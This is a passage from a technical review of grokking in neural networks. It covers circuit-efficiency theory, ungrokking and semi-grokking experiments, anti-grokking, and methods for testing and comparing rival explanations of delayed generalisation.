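The cost of each circuit depends on its weight norm. In a simple homogeneous network with κ layers, the output grows as the weight norm to the power κ, so producing a logit g takes a norm proportional to g^(1/κ). Varma and colleagues set κ to 1.2 and give the generalising and memorising circuits norms of 1 and 2 at strength 1. Weight decay adds the squared norms to the loss, multiplied by a constant α:

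α(g^(5/3) + 4m^(5/3)).

The training loss depends only on g + m, so the best mixture is the one with the lowest penalty for a given total. At that point, moving a little strength from one circuit to the other no longer changes the penalty:

(5/3)g^(2/3) = 4 × (5/3)m^(2/3), which gives g = 8m.

For a total logit of 9, the penalty is 32 + 4 = 36 if the generalising circuit supplies 8 and the memorising circuit supplies 1. It is 38.9 if the generalising circuit supplies all 9, and 155.8 if the memorising circuit does. The mixture has the lowest penalty of the three because the first small amount of memorising strength adds almost nothing to it.

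Varma and colleagues prove a general version, Theorem D.4, for circuits that produce identical logits on the training set. For κ below 2, each circuit's share is proportional to its norm at strength 1 raised to the power −2κ/(2 − κ). With κ = 1.2 the power is −3, so halving the norm multiplies the share by eight, as in the calculation above. The ratio of g to m would be 4 at κ = 1, 64 at κ = 1.5 and over 260,000 at κ = 1.8. When κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit accounts for all of the logits. At κ = 3, the penalty is g^(2/3) + 4m^(2/3), so the split of 8 and 1 gives a penalty of 8, compared with 4.3 for the generalising circuit alone.

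The theorem identifies the weights with the lowest loss, but training may not reach them. At κ = 3, the penalty rises steeply near zero. Once the memorising circuit had settled, the generalising circuit would grow only if it already had more than 1/64 of the memorising circuit's strength. Setting κ = 1.2 avoids this obstacle but corresponds to little more than one layer. Varma and colleagues say that their theory does not determine whether a real network ends up with a single circuit or with the mixture that semi-grokking requires.

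Each circuit's strength is the product of two trainable factors, which control how fast it is learned. The first factor starts at 0 for both circuits. The second starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising one. Each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, so the generalising circuit initially grows 40,000 (1/0.005²) times more slowly. It starts to grow noticeably at around step 2,500 and then replaces most of the memorising circuit.

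The settings also determine where training converges. The memorising circuit alone would converge to a logit of about 6.7 and a norm of about 9.8. The final mixture has a total logit of about 8.2 and a norm of about 5.5, so it has both a lower training loss and smaller weights.

In this model, weight decay drives generalisation indirectly, by stopping the memorising circuit from reducing the training loss to zero. The remaining gradient of the training loss acts equally on g and m, but the penalty on g is almost zero while g is small, so the generalising circuit keeps growing. At the balance point of the memorising circuit, the remaining gradient is (20/3)αm^(2/3), so halving α nearly doubles the wait before generalisation, as it does in many real networks.

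Removing an ingredient from the model prevents grokking. When Varma and colleagues raised the generalising circuit's norm from 1 to 4, test loss stayed high. They report that this circuit never grew, although by their formula it should eventually get a ninth of the total, still far too little to outweigh the memorising circuit. When they started both second factors at 1, so that the circuits learned equally fast, test loss fell with training loss. The model shows that the ingredients are sufficient for grokking, but Varma and colleagues built them into it, so the evidence that real networks have them must come from elsewhere.

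### Why more data favours the rule

Varma and colleagues derive the greater efficiency of generalising circuits from the size of the training set. Suppose a network trains with weight decay on some examples, and then we add one more. On average, the new solution can't be more efficient than the old one, because a more efficient solution would also have been better for the original examples. If the old solution already gets the new example right, it doesn't need to change. Otherwise the network needs extra weight norm to fit the example.

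A general rule gets new examples right, so its efficiency should not depend on the amount of data, whereas a memorising circuit gets nearly all of them wrong and should become less efficient as the training set grows. With fewer than about five examples, memorising is presumably more efficient than building a clock face, so the two circuits should be equally efficient at some larger size, called the critical dataset size. Weight decay favours the generalising circuit well above this size, where the network should grok, and the memorising circuit well below it. A very small table may have too few examples in total to reach the critical size.

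The critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, which determines how strongly training favours the more efficient circuit but not which circuit is more efficient. In the simulation, α drops out of the comparison between g and m, but this relies on both circuits having the same κ. If their logits grew with different powers of their norms, one circuit could be more efficient at small logits and the other at large logits. Weight decay affects the size of the logits, so it could then change the critical size. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency is hard to define precisely, and their ungrokking experiments test whether the critical size is independent of weight decay.

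The speed of grokking can depend on the mix of facts in the training data rather than their number. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) applies the account to transformers that learn basic facts and facts that follow from them. A memorising circuit has to store both kinds, while a generalising circuit stores only the basic facts, at most twice each, and derives the rest. With ten derived facts for every basic one, the memorising circuit stores 11 facts per basic fact and the generalising circuit at most 2. Enlarging the dataset without changing this ratio does not change their relative efficiency, and it did not make grokking faster. Raising the ratio did make grokking faster, as did stronger weight decay. In modular addition the set of numbers is fixed, so adding equations always raises the number of facts per symbol.

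Researchers disagree about how network size affects the critical dataset size. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) extends the account to networks of different sizes. With a fixed amount of data, networks pass from memorising to semi-grokking and then grokking as they grow, which implies that larger networks have a smaller critical dataset size. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports the opposite for language models. The efficiency argument alone does not predict either result, because a larger network might make either circuit more efficient.

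### Measuring efficiency

Varma and colleagues tested the effect of training-set size on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. To measure memorising alone, they trained networks on equations with random answers, which no rule can predict. To measure the generalising circuit, they trained networks on large parts of the addition table and checked that the clock-face cosines made up more than 95% of the logits' norm. They varied the training-set size, weight decay and random seed, and recorded each network's weight norm and its logit for the correct answer.

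The averages matched the prediction. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to learn, while the norm of the generalising networks stayed about the same.

Individual runs varied widely. Generalising networks with larger norms did not visibly have larger logits, except when comparing runs with the same seed and the same amount of data. The memorising networks varied even more in norm, and the most efficient of them could be more efficient than generalising ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that a network's starting weights determine which version of a circuit it learns. In modular addition, for instance, some sets of frequencies may need less norm than others. The critical size would then differ between runs and is better thought of as a range.

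The measurement also doesn't cover dataset sizes near the critical size, where it matters most to the theory. The generalising networks were trained on large datasets, but Varma and colleagues estimate that the critical size is somewhat below 1,500 equations, or about 12% of the table. They have to assume that the rule's efficiency stays constant down to that size.

### Why the generalising circuit is slow

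Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the account assumes generalising circuits develop slowly but does not explain why. They also do not explain why the time to grok rises so steeply as the training set shrinks. They accept that large initial weights could slow the learning of the generalising circuit in image tasks, but they expect another cause in arithmetic tasks.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that a circuit may form slowly at first because its parts are useful only in combination. While all the parts are rough, improving any one of them barely lowers the loss, so the gradient for each part is small. As the parts improve, each makes the others more useful, and learning accelerates. The two factors in the simulation behave this way.

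Some evidence for this comes from a task in which a transformer had to continue a repeated sequence of random symbols. One part of the circuit records which symbol came before each position, another uses that record to find the earlier occurrence of the current symbol, and neither part helps without the other. The network acquired the ability suddenly even when it was trained on new sequences at every step, which left nothing to memorise. Slow learning can therefore occur without a competing memorising circuit. The same task produced grokking when there were only 512 training sequences.

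### Weight decay and its substitutes

Varma and colleagues regard their account's reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation, since networks can grok without it. They speculate that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits in some other way, which adds to the effect of weight decay. Less weight decay would then slow grokking but never prevent it. This is plausible, but until someone identifies and measures the other effect, the account makes no definite prediction about training without weight decay.

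Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, challenge this more directly. They trained a transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked, then used it as a teacher for another transformer learning the same operations modulo 107. They trained the student to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the correct answers, a method called knowledge distillation. With 20% of the table, students generalised rapidly even without weight decay, and their weight norms rose. Without a teacher, networks had not generalised after 30,000 iterations. Singh and colleagues conclude that their results refute explanations based on weight decay or a falling norm, and that grokking is possible below the critical dataset size.

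The experiment shows that a network can generalise while its norm rises. It is weaker evidence against the efficiency account, because a teacher adds information that the training equations do not contain. Singh and colleagues also define the critical size differently, as the amount of data below which networks in their experiments fail to generalise. Their threshold of about 25% is twice Varma and colleagues' estimate of the point of equal efficiency, so Singh and colleagues' networks without a teacher may only have needed more time. When they compared networks trained without a teacher on 30% of the table, only those with weight decay grokked.

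### Norm, logits and the choice of penalty

A network can have the same total norm with very different mixtures of circuits. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports pairs of checkpoints (saved states of a network during training) with almost equal norms but very different test accuracy. This is expected if the network can shift norm between circuits, but it contradicts the idea that norm alone determines generalisation.

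In all 15 of Truong and colleagues' runs of a feed-forward network, the network generalised by the time it had fitted the training set, and its squared norm ended at 1.64 to 1.97 times its value at that point. That fits the view that generalisation is delayed only when the network must first escape an inefficient memorising solution. But norms from different moments in training do not measure efficiency directly, because the logits also differ.

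Experiments at a fixed norm give better evidence about the role of logits. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, holding the norm 15% higher more than tripled the time to generalise. Dividing the logits by a constant, so that their scale matched that of the lower-norm network, removed 83 to 89% of the added delay. The simulation suggests that this happens because larger logits on training examples leave a smaller gradient to strengthen the generalising circuit. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, however, the norm did not act through the scale of the logits.

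The result of the competition may also depend on which norm the training method penalises. Varma and colleagues' theorem covers penalties on other powers of the weights. With a penalty on their absolute size, only the most efficient circuit remains once κ reaches 1, instead of 2. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) measures a network by its largest single weight, which is related to the solutions that Adam tends to find. It proves that, in modular addition, networks with a small maximum weight can generalise from far fewer examples than networks with fixed features need, though the latter can also fit the training set perfectly. The proof supports the claim that small weights favour the rule, but it does not show that the sum of squares, on which Varma and colleagues base efficiency, is the right way to measure them.

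## Semi-grokking and ungrokking as tests of the hypotheses

Each hypothesis was first proposed to explain a delay that researchers had already observed. Varma and colleagues also used theirs to predict behaviour that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. Their predictions concern training sets near the critical dataset size, where memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. In what they call ungrokking, a network that has generalised should go back to memorising if it trains further on a much smaller dataset. In what they call semi-grokking, a network trained from scratch near the critical size may generalise late and only in part.

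### Ungrokking

On a small enough dataset, weight decay should shift weight norm back to the memorising circuit, the reverse of its effect during grokking. Test accuracy should then fall while training accuracy stays perfect.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset. They used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494, each about 25% larger than the last, and ten random seeds per size. Training accuracy remained perfect throughout, but test accuracy fell close to zero on the smallest subsets, settled at middling values on intermediate ones, and stayed high on larger ones.

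They also repeated the experiment with different strengths of weight decay. As the theory predicts, this did not change the subset size at which test accuracy collapses, and the curves of final accuracy against subset size almost coincided.

Networks often lose an old skill when they train on new examples, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Varma and colleagues regard ungrokking as a special case in which they can predict more about the loss. They expect it to occur even if the experimenter only removes examples, to set in sharply as the remaining training set shrinks, and to be equally large whatever the strength of weight decay.

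Nine other tasks, in modular arithmetic and permutations, gave similar results after 100,000 steps of training on the reduced data. Test accuracy often fell nearly to zero. For most of these tasks, it fell at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay.

Ungrokking in these experiments was not an exact reversal of grokking. The networks had first trained on the whole table, including the test sums they later got wrong, so they had never had to generalise to unseen sums. But they had learned the clock-face method, so they lost a general rule as well as individual answers. A closer reversal would start with a network that had grokked on 30% of the table and then remove most of that 30% from its training data.

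Varma and colleagues also compared how much the two circuits contributed to the correct answer's logit after training on the reduced data. At a fixed weight norm, the ratio of generalising to memorising logits rose steadily with subset size, by a factor of about a million overall. The largest subset was 3.8 times the size of the smallest, so the ratio grew roughly as the tenth power of the size. At that rate, making a subset 14% larger would take the generalising circuit from half as strong as the memorising one to twice as strong. This explains why the fall in accuracy looks so sharp, and why networks with evenly matched circuits are hard to find.

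### Semi-grokking

Ungrokking is a stronger test of the theory than semi-grokking, because the theory implies ungrokking but only allows semi-grokking. The theory does not determine whether evenly matched circuits end up as a mixture, which would give middling test accuracy, or whether one of them dominates. It would therefore also have been consistent with every network grokking either fully or not at all.

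Semi-grokking was also harder to produce. The time to generalise grows very steeply as the training set shrinks, the range of suitable sizes is narrow, and random starting weights affect how efficient each circuit is. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks from scratch, with ten seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. They hoped a few would happen to have an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising one, so that the two were equally efficient.

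At least six of the 200 networks clearly ended in semi-grokking, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps, or passed through several plateaus, before generalising fully.

Varma and colleagues examine one hand-picked run in detail, with a training set of 1,532 sums, 12% of the table. Test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. The weight norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. They suspect that the network learned a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient than the last but slower to learn. The sudden drop in norm fits that explanation, but they did not identify the separate circuits. Test loss rose again at about step 32 million, and they do not know why.

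Networks can therefore plateau at middling accuracy for a long time, but the evidence that any would stay there permanently is weak. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training.

They also don't explain why the 83% run's test accuracy spiked several times before settling, or why its training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. Barron and colleagues saw test accuracy repeatedly drop and recover in similar transformers trained with the same strength of weight decay, and stopped this by computing the loss more accurately. Rounding errors may have disturbed the semi-grokking run in the same way. Repeating the experiment with a more accurate loss calculation would show whether the plateaus occur without these errors.

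*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* reports semi-grokking in a separate set of transformers learning the same task. The experiments used embeddings of 32 to 64 coordinates and training sets of 2,000 to 4,000 sums, with 11 seeds for each combination. At every width, final accuracy was middling across a range of training set sizes spanning about 1,000 sums. This range ran from about 2,000 to 3,000 sums for the widest networks, while the narrowest needed 4,000 to come close to perfect accuracy.

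However, most of these results are averages over seeds, and the average would also be about 50% if half the networks generalised perfectly and the rest not at all. The paper shows an individual run with 3,000 sums that reached middling accuracy, which is better evidence. It also uses "ungrokking" for networks that never generalise because they have too little data, so its ungrokking results do not replicate the experiment in which a network generalises and then regresses.

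### Why the starting point matters

If relative efficiency alone decided the outcome, a network should reach the same accuracy on a given dataset whether it starts from random weights or from a generalising solution. Varma and colleagues found instead that one network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 sums, while networks first trained on the full table ended at about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. They conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

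The mismatch is also a problem for the model with only two circuits, although Varma and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. In the model, the logits grow as the weight norm raised to the power κ. When κ is below 2, the loss has a single minimum, so a network should end with the same mixture of circuits wherever it starts. When κ is above 2, the starting point can matter, but only one circuit remains. Once training has converged, neither case gives intermediate accuracy that also depends on the starting point.

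One possible explanation is that the networks trained from scratch had not converged. Another is that each family contains several circuits, and a network trained on the full table finds a more efficient generalising circuit than one trained on 2,000 sums. The network trained on 2,000 sums would then need more data before its less efficient circuit could compete with memorising.

A further measurement supports both explanations. Varma and colleagues found that, on the reduced datasets, networks that started from a generalising solution had a lower training loss in every case than networks that started from random weights. The networks trained from scratch had therefore not found the best available solution. Ungrokking probably gives the better estimate of where the most efficient circuits are evenly matched. It is also much faster than semi-grokking, as one would expect if networks learn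 to memorise faster than they learn to generalise.

### Training below the critical size

Singh and colleagues describe generalisation as impossible below their critical size, 25% of the table. A run by Varma and colleagues contradicts this, because it used 12% of a similar table and generalised fully after about 18 million steps. Singh and colleagues stopped at 30,000 steps.

The number of sums leads to the same conclusion. Singh and colleagues' smallest training set without a teacher had about 2,290 sums (20% of the table modulo 107), more than any training set in the semi-grokking experiment. A threshold measured with a fixed time limit only shows where generalisation becomes too slow to observe.

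The students that learned from a grokked teacher with 20% of the table were therefore probably above the critical size in Varma and colleagues' sense. The teacher helped them reach a solution faster, but weight decay would have favoured that solution anyway. To test the efficiency account, one could use a teacher to make a network generalise from about 500 sums, then remove the teacher and continue training with weight decay. If the account is right, the network should go back to memorising.

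Singh and colleagues also took a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 and continued training it modulo 107. Without a teacher, it soon lost its accuracy on the old modulus but quickly generalised on the new one. With a teacher, it kept the old skill and performed well on the new modulus with as little as 10% of the table. The loss of the old skill is ordinary catastrophic forgetting, because new examples had replaced the old ones. The rapid learning is more relevant here because it again shows that a network that starts with a suitable solution needs less data, or at least less time.

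They also saw something like a transient plateau. In this setting, with less data than their threshold, accuracy stayed at about 92% and then jumped to 100% near step 28,000.

A larger transformer that had to learn both moduli at once failed to generalise when either training set was below the threshold. When it learned only from two smaller grokked networks, it generalised on both moduli, even with 25% of the second table. Its accuracy on the second modulus stayed below 100%, which Singh and colleagues attribute to an imperfect teacher. An imperfect training signal can therefore produce middling accuracy without a balance between memorising and generalising circuits.

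### What the other hypotheses predict

Only the competition hypothesis came with published predictions of ungrokking and semi-grokking. The predictions of the other hypotheses have to be derived from their assumptions, and their proponents might not accept every step.

Liu and colleagues' representation theory allows partial generalisation, because a small training set may fix only part of the arrangement of the embeddings, but it does not explain ungrokking. Evenly spaced embeddings satisfy every equation that the training set imposes, so they also satisfy those of any subset. Reducing the training set gives the embeddings more freedom to move, but the effective loss stays at zero and has no gradient to move them.

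The theory also does not easily explain where semi-grokking occurs. Fixing the positions of 113 numbers takes about 111 independent equations, by the simple count used earlier for Liu and colleagues' critical amount of data. A random set of 1,500 sums supplies about 1,300, and even 390 sums supply about 270. The count is loose because it applies to ordinary, not modular, addition, but it suggests that the networks that memorised or stopped part way had enough information to arrange their embeddings.

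In *Omnigrok*'s toy model, weight decay didn't lead to a generalising solution when the training set was small enough, so a network that had generalised could regress after its training data was cut. But the hypothesis doesn't predict how small the dataset must be, and the simple rule that generalisation improves as large weights shrink suggests that weight decay shouldn't cause this regression. If memorising is more efficient on the small dataset, a network should need a smaller norm to produce the same logits after it has regressed. Recording both the norm and the logits during ungrokking would test this.

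On the lazy-to-rich account, a network that has generalised has already changed its features. Removing training examples does not restore the initial features, and if the network still fits the remaining examples, the loss gradient is too small to change its features much. Ungrokking therefore needs another force, such as weight decay. It would also produce a new memorising solution rather than the original lazy one, because the weights are no longer near their starting values.

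Weight decay could cause ungrokking in a similar way to misgrokking, by favouring a solution that does not suit the task. Lyu and colleagues produced misgrokking on an unchanged dataset of 32 examples, and test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly 50%.

Muşat's two-weight model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, can show how removing data could cause ungrokking. Suppose the model has to learn addition from the examples 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3. The only solution that fits both is w₁ = w₂ = 1. If we then remove the first example, every solution with w₁ + 2w₂ = 3 fits the data. The current weights still fit, so without weight decay they don't move. A small amount of weight decay moves them towards the solution with the smallest norm, (0.6, 1.2). With those weights, the model still gets 1 + 2 right, but it gives 1.8 for 1 + 1 and 7.8 for 3 + 5.

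In this example, weight decay determines how fast the slide is but, as long as it is small, hardly affects where the slide ends. So the competition hypothesis is not alone in predicting the most striking result of the ungrokking experiments, that the threshold does not move with weight decay, because any account in which weight decay leads to the smallest weights that fit the data predicts something similar. The competition hypothesis adds a reason why those weights should implement the rule when the dataset is large and encode memorised answers when it is small.

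A random walk would also tend to leave the generalising region after the training set is cut, because fewer examples leave a larger zero-loss set. Each sum removed makes the memorising part of that set roughly 113 times larger, by the count used earlier for the permutation table. Even a walk that favours regions of large volume would therefore stop favouring the generalising region at some dataset size, so this hypothesis can also account for a critical size. Middling accuracy could occur while the network moves from one region to the other.

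Two facts count against the random walk as an explanation of the experiments by Varma and colleagues. First, the networks were trained with full batches, so minibatch noise could not have moved the weights. Second, in Millidge's Bayesian version of the random walk, stronger weight decay favours solutions closer to zero. If those solutions are the ones that generalise, networks with stronger decay should keep generalising on smaller datasets. But on modular addition, the dataset size below which networks stopped generalising did not change with weight decay.

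The slingshot hypothesis makes no definite prediction. A spike might knock a network out of a generalising solution after the training set is cut, but it might equally help the network keep that solution or return to it. Most of Varma and colleagues' runs had no slingshots, so slingshots are not needed to explain the results.

| Hypothesis | Semi-grokking | Ungrokking with weight decay | Ungrokking without weight decay |
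|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between circuits | Possible near the critical size | Yes, below a size that does not depend on the strength of decay | No, unless something else favours efficient circuits |
| Difficulty of learning a representation | Possible if the data fix only part of the arrangement | No cause within the theory | No |
| Large weight norm | Not excluded | Possible, at an unspecified size | No clear cause |
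| Lazy-to-rich change | Possible if useful features form at different times | Possible, but not back to the initial features | Only with another force |
| Slingshots | No definite prediction | No definite prediction | No definite prediction |
| Random walk | Possible in passing | Yes, given enough noise and time | Yes, at a speed set by the noise |
| Steady drift under weight decay | Possible if the smallest-norm solution is partly right | Yes, if the smallest-norm solution for the new data generalises badly | No |

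### Losing generalisation without weight decay

Switching off weight decay when the dataset shrinks would separate several of these hypotheses. If the network still regressed, the steady drift could not be the cause. A random walk could still explain the regression, and so could an extended version of the competition hypothesis in which gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits. If the network kept generalising however long it trained, that would count against both of these explanations.

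Some networks, however, lose the ability to generalise even when their training set is not reduced. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with initial weights eight times the usual size and no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about 1 million steps and had fallen to about 50% by 10 million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell slightly and then stayed near its peak for a long time.

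Their abstract overstates the fall by describing it as a return to chance, which is 10% for ten digits. In a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, where chance is below 1%.

Prakash and Martin link the collapse to a few extreme weights, which they detect by shuffling the entries of a weight matrix and looking for eigenvalues larger than a random matrix should have. They found no such eigenvalues before or during generalisation. After the collapse, the first layer of the digit network had 7.5 on average, and two when they used weight decay. This is an association, so the extreme weights might be a by-product of whatever causes the collapse.

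Their measurements suggest that the addition network kept the clock-face method while other patterns grew and interfered with it. At peak accuracy, its three main clock-face frequencies accounted for about 89% of the strength of the embeddings. After the collapse they accounted for only 12%, but waves of the same frequencies remained in the average logits, with nearly 50 times their previous power.

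*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports the same pattern in a GPT-2-type transformer set up to grok. After the network had generalised, its test accuracy fell substantially while its training accuracy stayed mostly perfect.

As Prakash and Martin point out, the efficiency account does not predict anti-grokking, because the dataset does not shrink and there is no weight decay to favour one circuit over another. Anti-grokking does not refute the account, which concerns training with weight decay, but it weakens Millidge's observation that networks rarely "un-grok", which may hold only over the usual length of training.

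A random walk might explain the collapse in the digit network. Prakash and Martin trained it on batches of 200 images, which introduced some minibatch noise, and AdamW can turn very small gradients into sizeable steps. Softmax collapse cannot be the cause, because this network used squared error instead of cross-entropy. Repeating the run with full batches would show whether the noise matters.

Weight decay also seems to preserve a generalising mechanism in another setting. Varma and colleagues cite work on transformers that first learn to use information in their input but later, without weight decay, lose this ability and recall information from their weights instead. With weight decay, they keep the ability. Varma and colleagues suggest that using the input is the more efficient mechanism when the dataset is large enough.

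Generalisation can disappear even when the dataset is unchanged, so an ungrokking experiment without weight decay needs a control. One copy of the network should train on the small subset and another on the original dataset for the same number of steps. Only the difference between them would show the effect of removing data.

### Varying the noise and fixing the norm

The full-batch experiments showed that ungrokking does not need minibatch noise. Varying the batch size after the cut, while keeping the learning rate and weight decay fixed, could test whether noise contributes. If ungrokking is largely due to a random walk, smaller batches should make the network regress sooner. If it is due to drift under weight decay, batch size should matter little, and the time to regress should be inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay.

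Fixing the weight norm would separate the competition hypothesis from explanations that rely on a change in the norm. With weight decay switched off, rescaling the weights after every step, as Truong and colleagues do, could hold a network at the norm it had when it generalised. On a subset well below the critical size, the memorising circuit can produce larger logits than the generalising circuit at that norm. Larger logits lower the cross-entropy loss, so the competition hypothesis predicts that the network will regress to memorising even though its norm cannot change. The representation theory predicts that it will keep generalising.

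Under *Omnigrok*'s hypothesis, the result would depend on the norm chosen, because test loss varies with the norm even among networks that fit the training set. The experiment should therefore cover several norms. If the networks regressed at every norm, starting at about the same dataset size, that would favour the competition hypothesis, provided the logits of both circuits grow at the same rate with their weights. The runs would also need to be long, because a high norm would probably slow the change between circuits, as it did in Truong and colleagues' grokking runs.

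## How to compare explanations that are each partial

Two hypotheses conflict only if they answer the same question differently. Competition between circuits and steady drift under weight decay both predict that a network will regress on a small enough dataset, and both can be true of the same run. The drift explains how the weights move once the network has fitted its training data, while the competition explains why they end up at a solution that generalises when the dataset is large. It therefore helps to sort hypotheses by whether they explain preference, delay or drive before weighing the evidence.

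Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, is unusually clear about which questions a hypothesis leaves open. Kim studies linear models in which, as in ridge regression, only weight decay shrinks the part of the weights that the training data leave free. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and momentum β (the share of each step that the optimiser carries over to the next), that part shrinks from size w to size ε in about

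((1 − β)/(ηλ)) ln(w/ε)

steps. In a modular addition experiment, the delay was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). This accounts for delay and drive in networks with weight decay. Kim lists what it does not explain, including grokking without weight decay, the learning of new features, the effects of minibatch noise and the abruptness of the jump in accuracy. Evidence that a network learns new features late therefore adds to this account more than it contradicts it.

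*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) suggests that many explanations describe one process at different levels. That is plausible for an explanation of preference and an explanation of drive. But two hypotheses that name different drives for the same run, such as minibatch noise and weight decay, are compatible only if both drives contribute.

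### Causes that can replace one another

If a network still groks after an experimenter removes weight decay, then weight decay is not necessary for grokking in general. It may still have caused grokking in the runs that used it, because something else can take its place when it is removed. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), feed-forward networks learned modular addition with a penalty on the squares of the weights, on their absolute size or on the nuclear norm of the weight matrices. Weakening any of these penalties delayed generalisation. Nanda and colleagues found that dropout can also replace weight decay. A test of necessity therefore has to remove the substitutes too.

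Whether a cause is sufficient depends on the rest of the set-up. Manir and Rupa trained four-layer networks with different activation functions at two settings, which differed in learning rate, weight decay and width. With the GELU activation function, none of five networks generalised at the first setting and all five did at the second. With tanh, three generalised at the first and two at the second. Which of the two functions was better for grokking therefore depended on the setting.

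The GELU failures also show how easy it is to misidentify a cause. When comparing depths, Manir and Rupa suggest that the networks were stuck in a memorising solution. When comparing activation functions, they say that weight decay was too strong for the same kind of network to memorise at all. The second explanation fits their data better, since none of these networks reached 99% training accuracy.

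### Interventions and correlations

A change that comes just before generalisation may not cause it. Leon describes a study by Han and colleagues (2025) that tested two such changes. One was neural collapse, in which the internal vectors of examples with the same answer converge to a single point. It could appear while a network was still memorising, and the network generalised even when the experimenters suppressed it. The other was a move to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Preventing that move delayed generalisation.

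Neural collapse and flatness would both have looked like plausible causes from correlation alone. The interventions rule out neural collapse as a necessary cause and support a role for flatness, but they do not show that a lack of flatness causes the delay in ordinary runs. In some settings, keeping a network away from flat solutions created a delay that would not otherwise have occurred.

### Speeding up slow directions

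Other interventions change the gradient to try to shorten the delay. Grokfast, by Lee and colleagues (2024), takes a moving average of each weight's successive gradients, amplifies it and adds it to the current gradient. The idea is that the slow-changing part of the gradient, which the average preserves, leads to generalisation, while the fast-changing part leads to overfitting.

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2026) changes each gradient directly, without using past gradients. It splits a layer's gradient matrix into its singular directions and makes the network learn equally fast along all of them. On addition and multiplication modulo 79, 97 and 127, networks trained this way generalised within a few epochs, while ordinary gradient descent left them on a long plateau.

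Their toy model shows how unequal learning speeds can cause a delay. A linear classifier receives two features. The first has a variance of about 1 and determines the answer, while the second has a much smaller variance ε and is irrelevant. If the initial weight on the second feature is large, the decision boundary starts out tilted. The classifier soon gets the training examples right because they lie far from the true boundary, but it misclassifies test examples close to that boundary. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the misleading weight by 1 − ηε, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the weight takes about 10,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e. If both weights learn equally fast, it takes about ten steps.

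In the same model, a small initial weight on the second feature also removes most of the delay. The long delay requires both a large misleading weight and a slow direction, so changing either one shortens it. An experimenter who tried only one of these changes might conclude that the factor they changed was the whole explanation. The same caution applies to arithmetic tasks, because better embeddings, a lower weight norm and updates at right angles to the weights have each shortened the delay in some networks.

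A shorter delay shows that the intervention relieved something that was limiting the speed of generalisation. It is weak evidence about which solution training favours, since a faster optimiser could also reach a bad solution sooner. Even the limiting factor can remain unclear. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob found that dividing each column of the gradient matrix by its length also sped up grokking. This evens out the columns, but it also stops the updates from shrinking as the training loss approaches zero, so the benefit might come from larger updates. Two controls could separate these effects. One would equalise the directions but keep the gradient's original overall length, and the other would keep the length constant without equalising the directions.

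### Predicting the model size at which grokking begins

An explanation deserves more credit for predicting a new result than for fitting known ones. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fits the time to generalise in 297 runs that grokked with a single formula:

time ∝ width^(−0.27) × data share^(−2.04) × learning rate^(−0.50) × weight decay^(−0.64).

According to this formula, doubling the share of the table used for training cuts the time to about a quarter. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the time. But it has five adjustable numbers and describes runs whose outcomes were already known, so several hypotheses could be consistent with it.

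Song and Ye made a riskier prediction. If networks grok because they memorise faster than they generalise, measuring the two speeds separately should predict the network size at which grokking begins. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for ten primes between 97 and 139. They measured memorising speed by counting the epochs a network needed to fit an equally large set of random labels, and generalising speed by counting the epochs it needed to reach 99% accuracy on held-out equations.

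Small networks generalised faster than they memorised. Generalising and memorising both took less time as the networks grew, but memorising time fell more steeply, so the two curves crossed. Song and Ye expected grokking to begin at the size where the curves crossed. They defined its onset as the smallest size at which all ten seeds reached 99% training accuracy before 98% test accuracy.

The order of the ten primes was almost the same by predicted size as by observed size (correlation 0.988). The crossing also predicted the onset of grokking better than an estimate of how large a network must be to store the training set. However, grokking typically began at sizes 32% below the crossing. When Song and Ye required 99% test accuracy instead of 98%, the gap grew to about 51%. The ratio between observed and predicted sizes also changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating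 whenever those settings change.

The prediction was not fully independent of the result, because Song and Ye took the generalising time and the delay from the same test accuracy curves. They made a separate test by fitting formulas to the memorising and generalising times and extrapolating to larger primes. In these formulas, memorising time levels off at about three epochs as networks grow, while generalising time keeps falling. The range of network sizes in which memorising is faster therefore narrows as the prime increases, and disappears at a prime of about 168, where both times are about nine epochs.

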